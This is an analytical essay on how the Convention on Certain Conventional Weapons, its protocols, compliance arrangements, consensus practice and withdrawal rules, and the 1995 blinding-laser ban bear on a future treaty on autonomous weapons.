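# What the record of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons suggests for a treaty on autonomous weapons

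## The convention, autonomous weapons and the question

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts particular weapons because they cause combatants needless suffering or harm civilians and soldiers indiscriminately. "Conventional" means it excludes nuclear, chemical and biological arms. The treaty is part of international humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces may fight, and 128 states were parties to it in November 2026. It has no inspectors, no court and no penalties between states.

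Since 2014 the parties have also discussed autonomous weapons, which attack targets that no human operator has individually chosen, and they now plan to draft an instrument on them by the end of 2028. Armies have operated under the CCW's existing rules for decades. Their treatment of those rules is the closest thing to direct evidence of how they would treat new ones from the same forum, though this evidence is hard to use.

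### A framework with optional parts

Fifty-one states negotiated the convention, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*, and it came into force in December 1983. Its main text sets out which conflicts the rules cover, how a state joins or leaves, and how the parties amend the rules or add to them. The bans and restrictions on weapons are all in annexed protocols, each of which binds only the states that accept it.

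The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which convened the expert meetings that prepared the treaty, reprints the full text in the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005). Under Article 4 a joining state must accept "any two or more" of the protocols, and it can add others whenever it likes. So a government can be a CCW party in good standing without ever having accepted a rule on, say, incendiary weapons. UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, lists five protocols:

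- Protocol I (1980) prohibits weapons that injure mainly by fragments which X-rays cannot detect in the human body.
- Protocol II (1980) regulates landmines and booby-traps, and its 1996 revision, Amended Protocol II, prohibits anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find and requires the rest either to disable themselves after a time or to lie in fenced, marked and monitored areas.
- Protocol III (1980) prohibits attacks on civilians with weapons designed primarily to start fires or burn people, and limits the use of air-dropped ones near concentrations of civilians.
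- Protocol IV (1995) prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness.
- Protocol V (2003) obliges parties to record the explosive munitions they use and to deal with the unexploded and abandoned ones that remain after the fighting.

Membership varies by protocol. By UNODA's count, 126 states had joined the convention as of July 2023. Of these, 119 had accepted Protocol I, 115 Protocol III, 109 Protocol IV, 106 Amended Protocol II and 97 Protocol V. That order supports few conclusions. Protocol V may have the fewest parties because it is the newest of the five or because it is one of the more laborious to carry out, and the totals do not separate these explanations.

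Nearly all of these rules concern the use of a weapon in war. Protocol IV bans using or trading blinding lasers, but the Arms Control Association points out that parties may still develop and stockpile them. The treaties on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) also prohibit development, production and stockpiling. A protocol on autonomous weapons that followed the CCW pattern would limit how commanders use a system in battle but leave governments free to build it.

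They would also have to settle which wars the protocol covers. The convention originally applied only to wars between states. A 2001 amendment extended the older protocols to civil wars for states that accept it, but lets any later protocol set its own scope.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a legal news report, uses a nearly identical definition from United Nations guidance.

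The Israeli Harpy is an old example. Its crew launches this small unmanned aircraft towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. The aircraft circles until its sensor picks up a radar signal of a type stored in its memory, then dives onto the source and explodes. The crew chooses the area and the moment of launch, but nobody chooses the particular radar it attacks.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person who decides whether to attack. One example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite pictures, drone video and other data and marks objects such as vehicles or missile launchers on a map. Military staff then decide whether to strike them. Maven uses modern machine learning but does not meet the definition, because a person still makes that decision. Harpy meets it despite dating from the last century, so the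 difference between the two has little to do with how advanced the technology is.

This line matters for a treaty because it determines what the rules cover. If a protocol covered only weapons that work without human intervention, an army could use software to generate a thousand targets a day, give an officer a few seconds to approve each one, and stay outside the protocol, even though the software had done nearly all of the selecting. A manufacturer could exempt a weapon by adding an approval button, and a later software update could make the button unnecessary. But a definition that included every program that shapes a commander's choice of target would cover a good deal of ordinary military intelligence work, and the main military powers seem unlikely to accept that.

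Small differences in wording already change which weapons a description covers. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) describes systems that identify and engage targets "with varying degrees of autonomy", which could include many weapons now in service. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces a Swiss news report about weapons "capable of killing without a human giving the final order to fire". Harpy fits that description if the final order is the decision to hit a particular radar, but not if it is the launch of the aircraft. The experts' draft has its own definition, which will need the same scrutiny.

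The CCW's landmine rules are a closer precedent for autonomous weapons than their age suggests. Amended Protocol II defines a mine as a munition that explodes through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle". Few people would call a mine an autonomous weapon in the present sense, because it does not recognise or select targets, but the soldier who lays it does not know who will set it off, or when.

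The talks have moved slowly. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and that the parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, which has worked on the subject since 2017. The Group adopted eleven guiding principles in 2018 and 2019. In 2023 the parties instructed it to formulate elements of an instrument while taking into account "the example of existing Protocols within the Convention", so the governments treat the older protocols as a model. A Dutch representative reads out that phrase in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. A United Nations transcript records that the Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

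In December 2026 the Group had a new mandate to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028. The parties had approved the mandate on 21 November but had put off deciding whether the instrument would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

### Verification, enforcement and compliance

People who argue about weapons treaties often confuse verification, enforcement and compliance. Verification means gathering and judging evidence, by inspection or other means, on whether a party keeps a rule. Enforcement means penalizing a party that breaks it. Compliance means that the party keeps the rule, for whatever reason.

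Verification, enforcement and compliance can each occur without the others, as Protocol IV's ban on blinding lasers illustrates. Suppose a party secretly issues blinding lasers to its infantry, and the infantry uses them. An eye surgeon who recognises the burns on the retinas of the wounded supplies evidence for verification, and a foreign government that cuts off arms sales in response is engaged in enforcement. But every government may ignore the surgeon's findings, even if they are conclusive, and a government may impose sanctions based on its own undisclosed intelligence, which may be wrong. A country with no laser industry and no wish for one complies with Protocol IV without anyone having to check or threaten it.

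That last country has complied with the rule without being constrained by it. A treaty constrains a military only if it would have acted differently without the treaty. Constraint is much harder to establish than compliance because it depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and even a treaty with a good record of compliance may have changed nothing.

The CCW has limited provisions on compliance. Amended Protocol II and Protocol V each contain an article headed "Compliance", and in 2006 the parties agreed on an arrangement for consultation, national reports and a pool of experts. None of these measures provides for inspections, and no body under the convention can rule that a state has violated its obligations. The Arms Control Association's summary is therefore slightly too sweeping in describing the CCW as a convention that "lacks verification and enforcement mechanisms"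 and has no formal process for resolving doubts about compliance.

### Four questions in one

Whether a CCW instrument on autonomous weapons would constrain militaries depends on four questions: whether the parties would adopt a text, which states would join it, what it would forbid, and whether the states that joined would comply. People who disagree about the CCW are often answering different questions among these four.

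Adoption depends on negotiation, not on how armies behave in war. The CCW's parties work by consensus, so one state can block a decision that all the others want. Reuters reported that around 100 countries backed legally binding rules in November 2026, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those opposed, and the supporters did not secure the rules. A person could therefore think that states generally follow the CCW's rules and still expect this negotiation to fail.

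Article 7 of the convention makes joining more important than the number of parties alone suggests. When one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it remain bound only "in their mutual relations", unless the outsider formally agrees to accept and apply it. A state that accepted a protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore owe nothing under it to a rival that stayed out. If the only parties were states that neither had such weapons nor planned to acquire them, they would all comply, but the protocol would have almost no effect.

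The content of the rules affects who accepts them. The Arms Control Association noted in 2017 that China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States had all accepted Amended Protocol II, which regulates anti-personnel mines, while refusing to join the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans them. Whether wider acceptance justifies the weaker rules depends on how much those rules require of these states' armies and whether the armies follow them.

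When people ask whether a treaty "works", most mean whether states obey it, and the evidence for that comes from wars. But obedience alone is not enough to judge a treaty by, because a state with a veto over the text can remove whatever would interfere with its plans and then easily obey the rest. Even if states mostly obeyed rules made this way, that would be weak evidence of how they would treat a rule that did interfere with their plans.

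### The problem of inference

Armies have complied with some of the convention's five protocols better than others. None of the five has inspectors, so the lack of inspectors cannot by itself explain the difference.

Comparing the protocols can still reveal other causes. UNODA cites blinding lasers as a weapon that states banned before anyone had used it, whereas landmines were already in wide use when the parties wrote rules for them. The protocols also differ in how tightly they define their weapon and in whether a breach leaves plain traces on the victims. Any of these differences might account for a better or worse record, and with only five protocols, or six counting both versions of Protocol II, several explanations will often fit the same facts.

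Inspection may still be important. The CCW's history cannot settle this, because none of its protocols has inspectors and so there is no case to compare with the others. Inspectors might have added a great deal to the rules on mines but nothing to the ban on blinding lasers.

Finding out what verification adds requires looking at treaties that have it. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons are a natural pair to compare, since both ban possession outright and only the chemical one has an inspectorate. Comparing either with the CCW is harder. Inspectors can check a ban on possession by counting shells in a depot, but most CCW rules apply only when somebody uses the weapon. A difference in results between the chemical treaty and a CCW protocol could come from the inspectors, the wider ban or the weapons themselves. States also choose where to accept inspection, and may do so mainly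 where they already expect to comply.

Because the CCW has no inspectors, information about breaches comes from people who happen to see the evidence, such as surgeons, journalists, deminers, aid workers and enemy forces. They are fairly likely to notice a burn or a minefield, but they may not be able to tell whether a person or a program picked the target of a drone strike, because the wreckage can look the same. A low number of reported violations would therefore be weaker evidence of compliance for autonomous weapons than for most of the weapons the CCW already covers.

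## What the treaty says about compliance and withdrawal

The CCW lacks inspectors because the states that negotiated it could not agree on a way to check violations. Several governments wanted a compliance or monitoring mechanism from the start, according to UNODA's *CCW Compliance Mechanism*. During the talks of 1978 to 1980, West Germany proposed an article to set up a consultative committee of experts, and France co-sponsored it. Italy, which also backed the idea, described the committee as "competent to verify facts which might be alleged" and which might amount to violations. The proposal failed even though it was modest. The committee would have acted on allegations, and Italy mentioned neither routine inspections nor penalties.

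Four governments criticized the CCW's lack of compliance procedures in statements they made when signing it, all reprinted in the United Nations Treaty Collection. China, signing in September 1981, objected that the convention had no provision for supervising or verifying violations, "thus weakening its binding force". France regretted the omission and reserved the right to bring proposals to the first review conference. Italy expressed "great regret" and promised to raise the matter again at the earliest opportunity. The United States, signing in April 1982, warned that formal adherence "would be of little purpose" unless the parties were committed to ensuring compliance. It added that it had strongly supported other countries' proposals for special compliance procedures and might later make its own.

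The four governments saw the lack of verification as a defect in the treaty, but none made verification a condition of joining. China, whose criticism was the bluntest, ratified within seven months.

It is harder to say who blocked the committee, and why. In an analysis printed in the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Executive Report 104-1* (1995), US officials blamed "strong opposition from the Soviet bloc". They were writing fifteen years after the event and gave no reasons for that opposition. They also credited the United States with the proposal, but the American statement of 1982 credits other countries, and the French and Italian statements name West Germany. Soviet opposition is still easy to believe. Moscow generally treated on-site inspection as legalized spying at the time, and Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan between the conference's 1979 and 1980 sessions, starting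 a war that such a committee could have asked about. But this is a guess at the motive, and the Soviet Union cannot have been the only obstacle, because verification failed again in the 1990s, after the Soviet bloc had ceased to exist.

### The American plan of 1995

In March 1995 the Clinton administration asked the Senate to approve ratification quickly, so that the United States could attend the CCW's first Review Conference that autumn as a full party. The administration wanted to strengthen the landmine protocol there, partly by adding a verification commission. The commission could have sent fact-finding inspections wherever there were credible reports of violations. If the inspectors confirmed a violation, the matter could have gone to the UN Security Council, and individuals who "willfully or wantonly" put civilians in danger would have faced criminal liability. This proposal went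 well beyond the West German committee as Italy had described it, because it combined verification with possible enforcement.

Senator Richard Lugar asked why the Senate should approve a treaty that had no mechanism yet for verifying compliance. Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, replied that the CCW was a law-of-war treaty about the use of weapons, and that in war "it is typically much easier to see what the enemy is doing". It did not limit production or stockpiles, and such limits would have required intrusive inspection. He still called the lack of verification a defect.

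Matheson's first point has some merit, but his own testimony shows its limits. He told the senators that armies in Afghanistan, Cambodia and Angola had laid huge numbers of mines without marking or recording them, often to kill civilians. Everybody could see this. But most of the states concerned were not parties, and the original rules did not cover civil wars, so even a commission with full powers would have found no breach of the CCW. In those wars, the treaty's narrow scope was a bigger problem than its lack of inspectors.

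Matheson expected verification to be the hardest of the American proposals to win support for, because of "some sensitivity about that among nonaligned delegations", meaning those of states outside the Cold War alliances. He did not explain the sensitivity, but one plausible source is that five powers can veto any Security Council action against themselves or their friends, while the nonaligned states cannot. The US Senate was also wary, and approved ratification on the condition that any amendment creating a commission to verify compliance be submitted for its consent. The Senate might therefore have refused what the administration was promoting abroad.

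The Senate's resolution listed six objectives for the negotiation, and the protocol that the parties adopted in May 1996 met five of them at least in part. The text, which the ICRC reprints, extends the landmine rules to civil wars and makes the party that lays mines responsible for them. Its rules on self-destruction, fencing and detectability address three more objectives, though the Americans had wanted all mines to be detectable, not only anti-personnel ones. The sixth objective was an effective mechanism to verify compliance, but the text does not provide for a verification commission.

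Articles 13 and 14 of Amended Protocol II replaced it. Under Article 13 the parties undertake to consult each other on all issues related to the protocol's operation, meet every year and submit annual reports. The reports cover subjects such as legislation, mine clearance, technical requirements and efforts to inform soldiers and civilians about the protocol. They have no heading for violations by a government's own forces or suspected violations by anyone else's.

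Article 14, headed "Compliance", mostly sets out what each state must do at home. Each state must take steps to prevent and suppress violations by people, or on territory, under its jurisdiction or control, and must give its forces relevant instructions and training. It must also provide criminal penalties for people who, in breach of the protocol and in connection with an armed conflict, wilfully kill civilians or cause them serious injury. The prosecutor will usually work for the same government as the accused. The penalty requirement is a narrower version of the American plan for individual liability, under which putting civilians in danger would have been enough.

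Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, followed the same pattern seven years later. Its Articles 10 and 11 have the same headings as Articles 13 and 14 of the landmine protocol. Article 11 keeps the duties to instruct and train personnel and to consult over problems, but drops the duty to punish.

According to the Arms Control Association, the CCW has no formal process for resolving doubts about compliance, but Amended Protocol II does give its parties some ways to raise them. If one party found plastic anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot pick up along its border, and believed that a neighbour, also a party, had laid them, Article 14 would commit both states to consult and cooperate to resolve problems in applying the protocol. They could do so directly, through the UN Secretary-General or through "other appropriate international procedures". The complaining state could also raise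 the matter at the annual conference.

The landmine protocol gives parties a way to raise a concern about compliance but no way to settle it if the accused party denies a breach. Nobody can inspect that party's territory without its permission, and the conference is unlikely to pass judgment because it decides by consensus and the accused is one of the parties that must agree. The protocols on undetectable fragments, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers contain no article on compliance, so before 2006 a party that suspected a breach of one of them had to rely on ordinary diplomacy.

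### The compliance mechanism of 2006

Attempts to fill this gap took another decade. The *Final Document* of the CCW's Second Review Conference (2001) includes a South African paper proposing additional articles on consultations and compliance for the convention itself. In 2005 the chairperson-designate of an earlier CCW Group of Governmental Experts, which did not deal with autonomous weapons, proposed a new Article 7 bis to the group. The proposal cited an opinion by the UN's Legal Counsel and concluded that an amendment seemed the most appropriate way to introduce a compliance mechanism.

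The CCW Third Review Conference's *Final Document* (2006) records that the parties adopted a "Decision on a Compliance Mechanism" on 17 November 2006. They did this instead of amending the treaty. An amendment would have bound only the states that accepted it, probably after years of ratifications, while a conference decision could apply to every party at once. However, such a decision has less legal weight than an amendment because it does not add an article to the treaty.

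The CCW Third Review Conference's *Draft Decision on Compliance* (2006) describes the mechanism's three main parts in detail. The draft is dated 30 October, less than three weeks before adoption.

In the first part, the parties undertake to consult and cooperate over any concern about the fulfilment of their legal obligations under the convention or any protocol that binds them. This extended the procedure of Amended Protocol II to lasers, incendiaries and undetectable fragments. The draft, like Article 14 of that protocol, referred to "other appropriate international procedures", but UNODA's summary of the adopted decision calls them "voluntary". If the procedures are voluntary, a government can decline an inspection without having to argue about whether it is appropriate.

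Under the second part, each party reports every year on five subjects: dissemination of the rules to soldiers and civilians, technical requirements, legislation, technical cooperation, and "other relevant matters". These resemble the headings in Amended Protocol II, and again none covers violations. The decision also repeats the duties to legislate, punish and train, and applies them to all the protocols.

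The third part, the pool of experts, looks most like the committee that West Germany had wanted. Under the draft, each party may nominate one expert for each protocol's field. A party with a concern can ask for help, and the Secretary-General then chooses one or more experts from the pool in consultation with that party. The experts write a report with their views and recommendations, and other parties may request the report from the Secretary-General. The party that asked for help pays, unless someone volunteers the money.

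But the concern must relate to that party's "own legal obligations". The state that found plastic mines on its border could ask the experts whether its own minefields were lawful, but could not send them to question its neighbour. The West German committee would have examined allegations, which usually come from someone other than the accused state. The pool advises governments that already want to comply, which may help a small defence ministry with few lawyers, but it gives nobody a way to check on a government that does not want to comply.

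Probably nobody has used this service, but the published record does not establish that. UNODA's account of the mechanism mentions no request to the pool of experts, and neither do the yearly analyses for 2023 and 2024 by the CCW's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit. However, those analyses are mainly about reports, and a government worried about its own conduct might have asked discreetly.

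The reporting figures are much better. They come from the CCW Implementation Support Unit's *Compliance Annual Reports Analysis* (2024), which counts 833 reports since 2007. The table gives selected years, with the last column calculated from the unit's totals.

| Year | Parties | Reports | Share reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 102 | 28 | 27% |
| 2010 | 111 | 29 | 26% |
| 2013 | 115 | 49 | 43% |
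| 2017 | 123 | 58 | 47% |
| 2019 | 125 | 45 | 36% |
| 2022 | 125 | 60 | 48% |
| 2024 (to August) | 127 | 55 | 43% |

Reporting rose in the early 2010s, around the time the Fourth Review Conference set a deadline of 31 March and told the chairs of annual meetings to press for more reports. It has not risen much since. The reporting rate has averaged 38 per cent over the whole period and has never reached 50 per cent in any year. Forty of the 126 parties that the unit classified had never sent a report by 2024, and 26 of them had joined before the mechanism existed. Three parties, all European, had reported every year.

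This is a poor result for a duty that takes so little effort, and it is some evidence of how seriously governments take a CCW commitment that has no penalty. Nineteen of the forty non-reporters are in Africa, eleven in Asia and eight in the Americas, and many may lack the staff to report. The result is weaker evidence about how armies behave, because an army can follow or break the rules whether or not its government reports.

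The contents of the reports would not help anyone tell the difference. Of the 55 parties that reported in 2024, 49 said they had made no change in how they spread information about the rules, and 44 said the same of their legislation. Five kept their reports confidential. The CCW Implementation Support Unit's *Compliance Annual Reports Analysis* (2023) also counted 55 reports the year before, six of them confidential, and most parties again had nothing new to report about how they spread information.

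The annual meeting that considers these reports does give governments a chance to confront each other. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* lists a paper on compliance with the "norms and principles" of international humanitarian law, so the subject does come up. But the meeting depends on its participants' cooperation. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that delegates met only informally in November 2024, because Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the others restricted the participation of observers.

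### Whether the treaty requires consensus

Russia could do this because the parties act by consensus, although the treaty does not explicitly require them to.

Article 8 covers amendments and new protocols. Any party may propose one, and if a majority of the parties agrees, with a minimum of eighteen, the Secretary-General must call a conference. The conference "may agree upon" amendments or additional protocols, which it adopts "in the same manner as this Convention". The article does not use the word "consensus" or specify how many votes are needed to adopt a text, although it does set a threshold for calling the conference.

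In *Majorities, Not Consensus*, the political scientist Rosert (2021) argues that consensus is a tradition of the CCW and not an explicit requirement. States adopted the convention without a vote in 1980, which seems to favour consensus, but she explains that the delegates did not vote because they could not agree on how to vote. She cites a 1995 opinion by the UN's Office of Legal Affairs, which held that a procedure that arose from a failure to decide did not bind later conferences, and that the parties were free to choose another.

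The rules of procedure do not settle the matter. Rule 34 of the Review Conferences, as Rosert describes it, refers back to Article 8, which refers back to 1980. When the parties adopted these rules in 2001 and 2006, the president read out the same statement, affirming that they "have proceeded on the basis of consensus" and had taken no decisions by vote. The statement describes past practice, but the parties have since relied on such descriptions as if they were rules. Under Rule 28 of the CCW Amended Protocol II Annual Conference's *Rules of procedure for annual conferences of the High Contracting Parties* (2013), the conference decides "in accordance with established practice under the Convention", though this practice does not override Article 8 on calling a conference. A majority can therefore call a conference against the wishes of a minority, but by custom the conference cannot adopt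 anything if a single state objects.

Rosert wants the parties to keep consensus as an aim and allow a two-thirds vote when it fails. Her legal argument seems sound, though an opinion from UN lawyers does not bind the parties. In practice, the change would be difficult because each conference has to adopt its rules of procedure before it can use them. A government that values its veto over weapons negotiations will presumably object to rules that abolish it. Supporters of the change would then have to adopt the rules by a vote over that objection, before any rule allowing such a vote was in force. They would also risk losing the states whose participation is the main reason for negotiating in the CCW.

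Article 8 also allows all states represented at a conference on a new protocol to take part fully, including states that never joined the CCW. Read literally and combined with the custom of consensus, this could let a non-party help block a protocol on autonomous weapons. Once a conference has adopted a protocol, it comes into force six months after any twenty states have accepted it, so no state can hold it up by staying out.

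### Leaving the treaty

Under Article 9, a party can withdraw from, or "denounce", a single protocol or the whole convention. A party that denounces the convention also leaves all its protocols. The party must notify the UN Secretary-General but need not give reasons. The denunciation takes effect one year after the Secretary-General receives the notice.

However, if the state is engaged in an armed conflict or an occupation when the year expires, it remains bound until the conflict or occupation ends and protected people, such as prisoners of war, have been released and repatriated. Under a protocol with provisions on UN peacekeeping, such as Amended Protocol II, the obligations also last until any UN force in the area has finished its work.

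Suppose a state at peace gives notice on 1 March 2027 that it is leaving Amended Protocol II, and expects to be free of it on 1 March 2028. On 10 January 2028 war breaks out with a neighbour that has also accepted the protocol. The state is still at war on 1 March, so it must keep recording its minefields and fencing them where the protocol requires it. The war ends on 30 June 2030 and the last prisoners go home that November. If a UN force patrols the border until spring 2033, the protocol binds the state until then, six years after it gave notice.

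If the war instead starts on 2 March 2028, the protocol does not restrict the state's mines at all, because the state left it the day before. The outcome depends on whether the state is at war on the day its year's notice ends. Article 9 therefore stops a government from abandoning inconvenient rules in the middle of a war, which is probably when it would be most tempted. It offers little protection against a government that plans its war more than a year ahead. A state can also give notice during a war and leave when the year ends, provided that the fighting and the other operations are over by then.

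The exception can also produce strange results, because Article 9 applies it even when the conflict has nothing to do with the weapon in question. A state that has accepted the 2001 amendment on civil wars and has fought a small insurgency for decades might never be free to leave.

If the parties adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons and annex it to the CCW, Article 9 will apply to it as well. If that protocol restricted only use, the year's notice would matter less than it does under a treaty that bans possession, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government leaving that convention still has to build an arsenal, while a government leaving the protocol could have its systems ready on the day it left.

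No state appears to have tested any of these provisions. The Treaty Collection records no denunciation of the convention or of its three original protocols. It lists Amended Protocol II and Protocols IV and V on separate pages, so a withdrawal from one of those would not appear there. Membership totals give no sign of a withdrawal from Protocol IV or V. Rosert's table for January 2021 lists 109 parties to Protocol IV and 96 to Protocol V, and by UNODA's count neither total had fallen by July 2023. A new party could offset a withdrawal in these totals, but governments and campaigners are unlikely to have overlooked one.

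No state has left the CCW in more than forty years. That may be a sign of success, but a government that dislikes a CCW rule also has easier options than leaving. It can decline to join the protocol that contains the rule, or join with a reservation, as the United States did with Protocol III. It can also break the rule and deny it, knowing that nobody will come to inspect. Some states may never have found the rules burdensome. Five European states gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They did not need to leave Amended Protocol II as well, because it regulates those mines without banning them.

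The same rules can thus require large changes in one army's practice and none in another's. Major General Michael Byron, who appeared beside Matheson in 1995, told the senators that the original landmine protocol would not have affected American use of mines in the Gulf War, because US doctrine already met or exceeded its standard. A reader could not learn this from the protocol alone. Nor does the text of Amended Protocol II show whether the officer who lays mines in January 2028 has heard of it, or would fence the field if he had. The text establishes what his government owes and to whom, but how armies behave has to be learned from the history of the weapons.

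## Weapons banned before armies used them: undetectable fragments and blinding lasers

Protocol I bans weapons that injure mainly by undetectable fragments, such as splinters of glass or plastic. It is one sentence long and has more parties than any other CCW protocol. The ICRC also lists the rule as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have accepted the protocol.

There is little sign that any army wanted a weapon designed to injure with undetectable fragments. According to the US Senate committee's 1995 report, the American military had no interest in one, and such fragments would make it harder to treat wounded civilians and American soldiers. This evidence concerns one army, but the reasoning applies to most. A steel fragment disables a soldier at least as well as a plastic one, and whether X-rays can detect it matters only once he is in hospital and out of the battle.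 Armies have had other reasons to use non-metallic materials. Germany made landmines with glass cases in the Second World War, partly so that metal detectors would miss them. Protocol I does little to restrict such choices, because it covers only weapons whose primary effect is to injure with undetectable fragments. The Senate report notes that munitions with plastic casings or internal parts remain lawful.

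Perfect compliance with this rule therefore shows very little, because armies would have behaved the same way without it. The proposals that failed are more informative. According to the Senate report, the nonaligned states tried in the 1970s to prohibit modern fragmentation weapons, incendiaries and high-velocity rifle ammunition such as that of the American M-16. Armies relied on all of these. The conference banned outright only undetectable fragments, which nobody was using. It restricted some uses of incendiaries and left ordinary fragmentation weapons and rifle ammunition unrestricted.

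### How states came to ban blinding lasers

Blinding lasers are a better test because several governments had spent money on them. The eye focuses a visible or near-infrared beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, making the beam about 100,000 times more intense. A beam too weak to harm skin can therefore permanently destroy central vision.

Armies may have used these weapons before states banned them, although UNODA's account says they had not. Haystead (1997), in *Optical warfare*, repeats claims that Vietnamese forces blinded Chinese soldiers with Soviet lasers in the 1970s, though he concedes that no documents support them. He also mentions reports that a British ship-mounted laser helped bring down three Argentine aircraft in 1982. Michael Heseltine, then Britain's defence secretary, told Margaret Thatcher in a now-declassified 1983 letter that the navy had taken the laser to the South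 Atlantic but had not used it. US military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq War. If armies did use lasers to blind, they probably did so on a small scale.

According to Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973. The proposal made little headway for twenty years. Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that when Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Governments that opposed regulation argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 to examine the technology and the injuries. France called for a conference to review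 the CCW in 1993 because of landmines, and Sweden had to press hard to keep open the possibility of a new protocol.

By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on blinding lasers, and only the United States opposed any such protocol. Because decisions required consensus, its objection could have been enough to block one. Michael Matheson, the State Department lawyer who appeared before the Senate that March, said that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit.

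The American position changed within nine months. In the spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a blinding laser for sale at an arms fair in South-East Asia, so American soldiers might soon have faced one. In May the campaign group Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress urged the Pentagon to prohibit the deliberate use of lasers to blind. The defence secretary, William Perry, found little support for blinding among senior officers. One of his officials, Jan Lodal, said many people were uncomfortable with it and there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. On 1 September the Pentagon announced a ban on using lasers specifically designed to blind permanently and said it would support a treaty.

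The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September and adopted Protocol IV on 13 October. The protocol's definition closely follows the Pentagon's announcement. France took "specifically designed" to mean exclusively designed, which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose. The ICRC persuaded the delegates to write the broader American reading into the text, so the ban covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The United States had dropped its objection after deciding that it could do without the weapon, and it then had a large say in how the protocol defined it.

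### What became of the programmes

Human Rights Watch (1995) named ten American programmes in its May report. The military said all of them were meant to disrupt optical equipment, from binoculars to infrared sensors, but the group concluded that all could apparently blind people too. Some of these and similar projects ended for reasons unrelated to the ban.

| System | Intended use | What happened | Apparent cause |
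|---|---|---|---|
| C-CLAW (US Army) | Blinding tank periscopes and other optical sensors | Army ended it in December 1983 | Research priorities |
| Coronet Prince (US Air Force) | Disabling the optics of air defences from an aircraft | Tests ended by 1990, but classified projects used the results | Budget cuts |
| Laser Dazzle Sight (British navy) | Dazzling pilots who attacked ships | Navy discontinued it before the ban | Unclear |
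| Laser Countermeasure System (US Army) | Disabling optics from a rifle mount | Pentagon cancelled it in October 1995 | The campaign and negotiations for a ban |
| Stingray (US Army) | Disabling optics from an armoured vehicle | By 1997 troops used it only to detect optics, and it had no production money | Partly the new restrictions, partly funding |
| ZM-87 (Norinco, China) | Injuring eyes and damaging sensors from a tripod | Norinco apparently withdrew it from sale by 1996 | Probably the ban |

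NZPA-AP's *Blinding-ray cancelled* reported on the C-CLAW project in 1984. The project ended more than a decade before Protocol IV was adopted, so the protocol cannot explain its end. The manager of the Coronet Prince programme told Haystead that eye-safety rules had never influenced it.

The Laser Countermeasure System is the clearest case of a weapon that the ban stopped. On 31 August 1995 the U.S. Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for 50 prototypes and 25 training units, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). It planned to buy about 2,500 in all for $275 million. The device could burn a retina from 3,000 feet away. On 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were settling the text, the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop. The Army had already spent $23 million, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* (1995). Defense Secretary William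 Perry's spokesman said the United States should take the lead by "swearing off" lasers intentionally designed to blind.

Protocol IV arguably did not require the cancellation. Army lawyers had concluded in 1994 that the system would survive a ban on lasers designed solely to blind, because its main purpose was to disable optics. The final text was broader than that, but it exempted incidental blinding by lasers used against optical equipment. The protocol also did not come into force until July 1998. John Gresham, an Army manager, blamed the cancellation on the public stigma attached to laser weapons. Stigma and a wish to lead the negotiations explain the decision better than legal obligation does. Even so, the Army had wanted the weapon five weeks earlier, so the cancellation is evidence of constraint and not merely of compliance.

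The Army did keep part of the technology. The successor programme used a low-powered beam to find enemy optics by their reflections, without trying to damage them. Haystead reports that the same manufacturer, Sanders, was to produce 249 of these devices for $16.8 million. The original contract was for the same sum, which suggests that the Army redirected it.

There is less evidence on the ZM-87. Norinco's brochure advertised that the weapon could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, and gave a range of two to three kilometres for direct injury. In 1996 Doswald-Beck saw "indications" that the company had withdrawn it from the market, and China's delegate had welcomed the protocol in Vienna. But the withdrawal does not show what the Chinese army kept or developed.

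### What the protocol still permits

The parties to Protocol IV may still make and stockpile blinding lasers, although ten states wanted a ban on production. Four states opposed the ban, arguing that it would require verification and that the conference had no time to negotiate the issue. The chairman also thought it would need intrusive verification. The lack of inspectors thus affected what the protocol prohibits as well as how well anyone can check compliance. Lack of time also helped defeat an Austrian article on compliance, although it would only have committed the parties to consult and cooperate.

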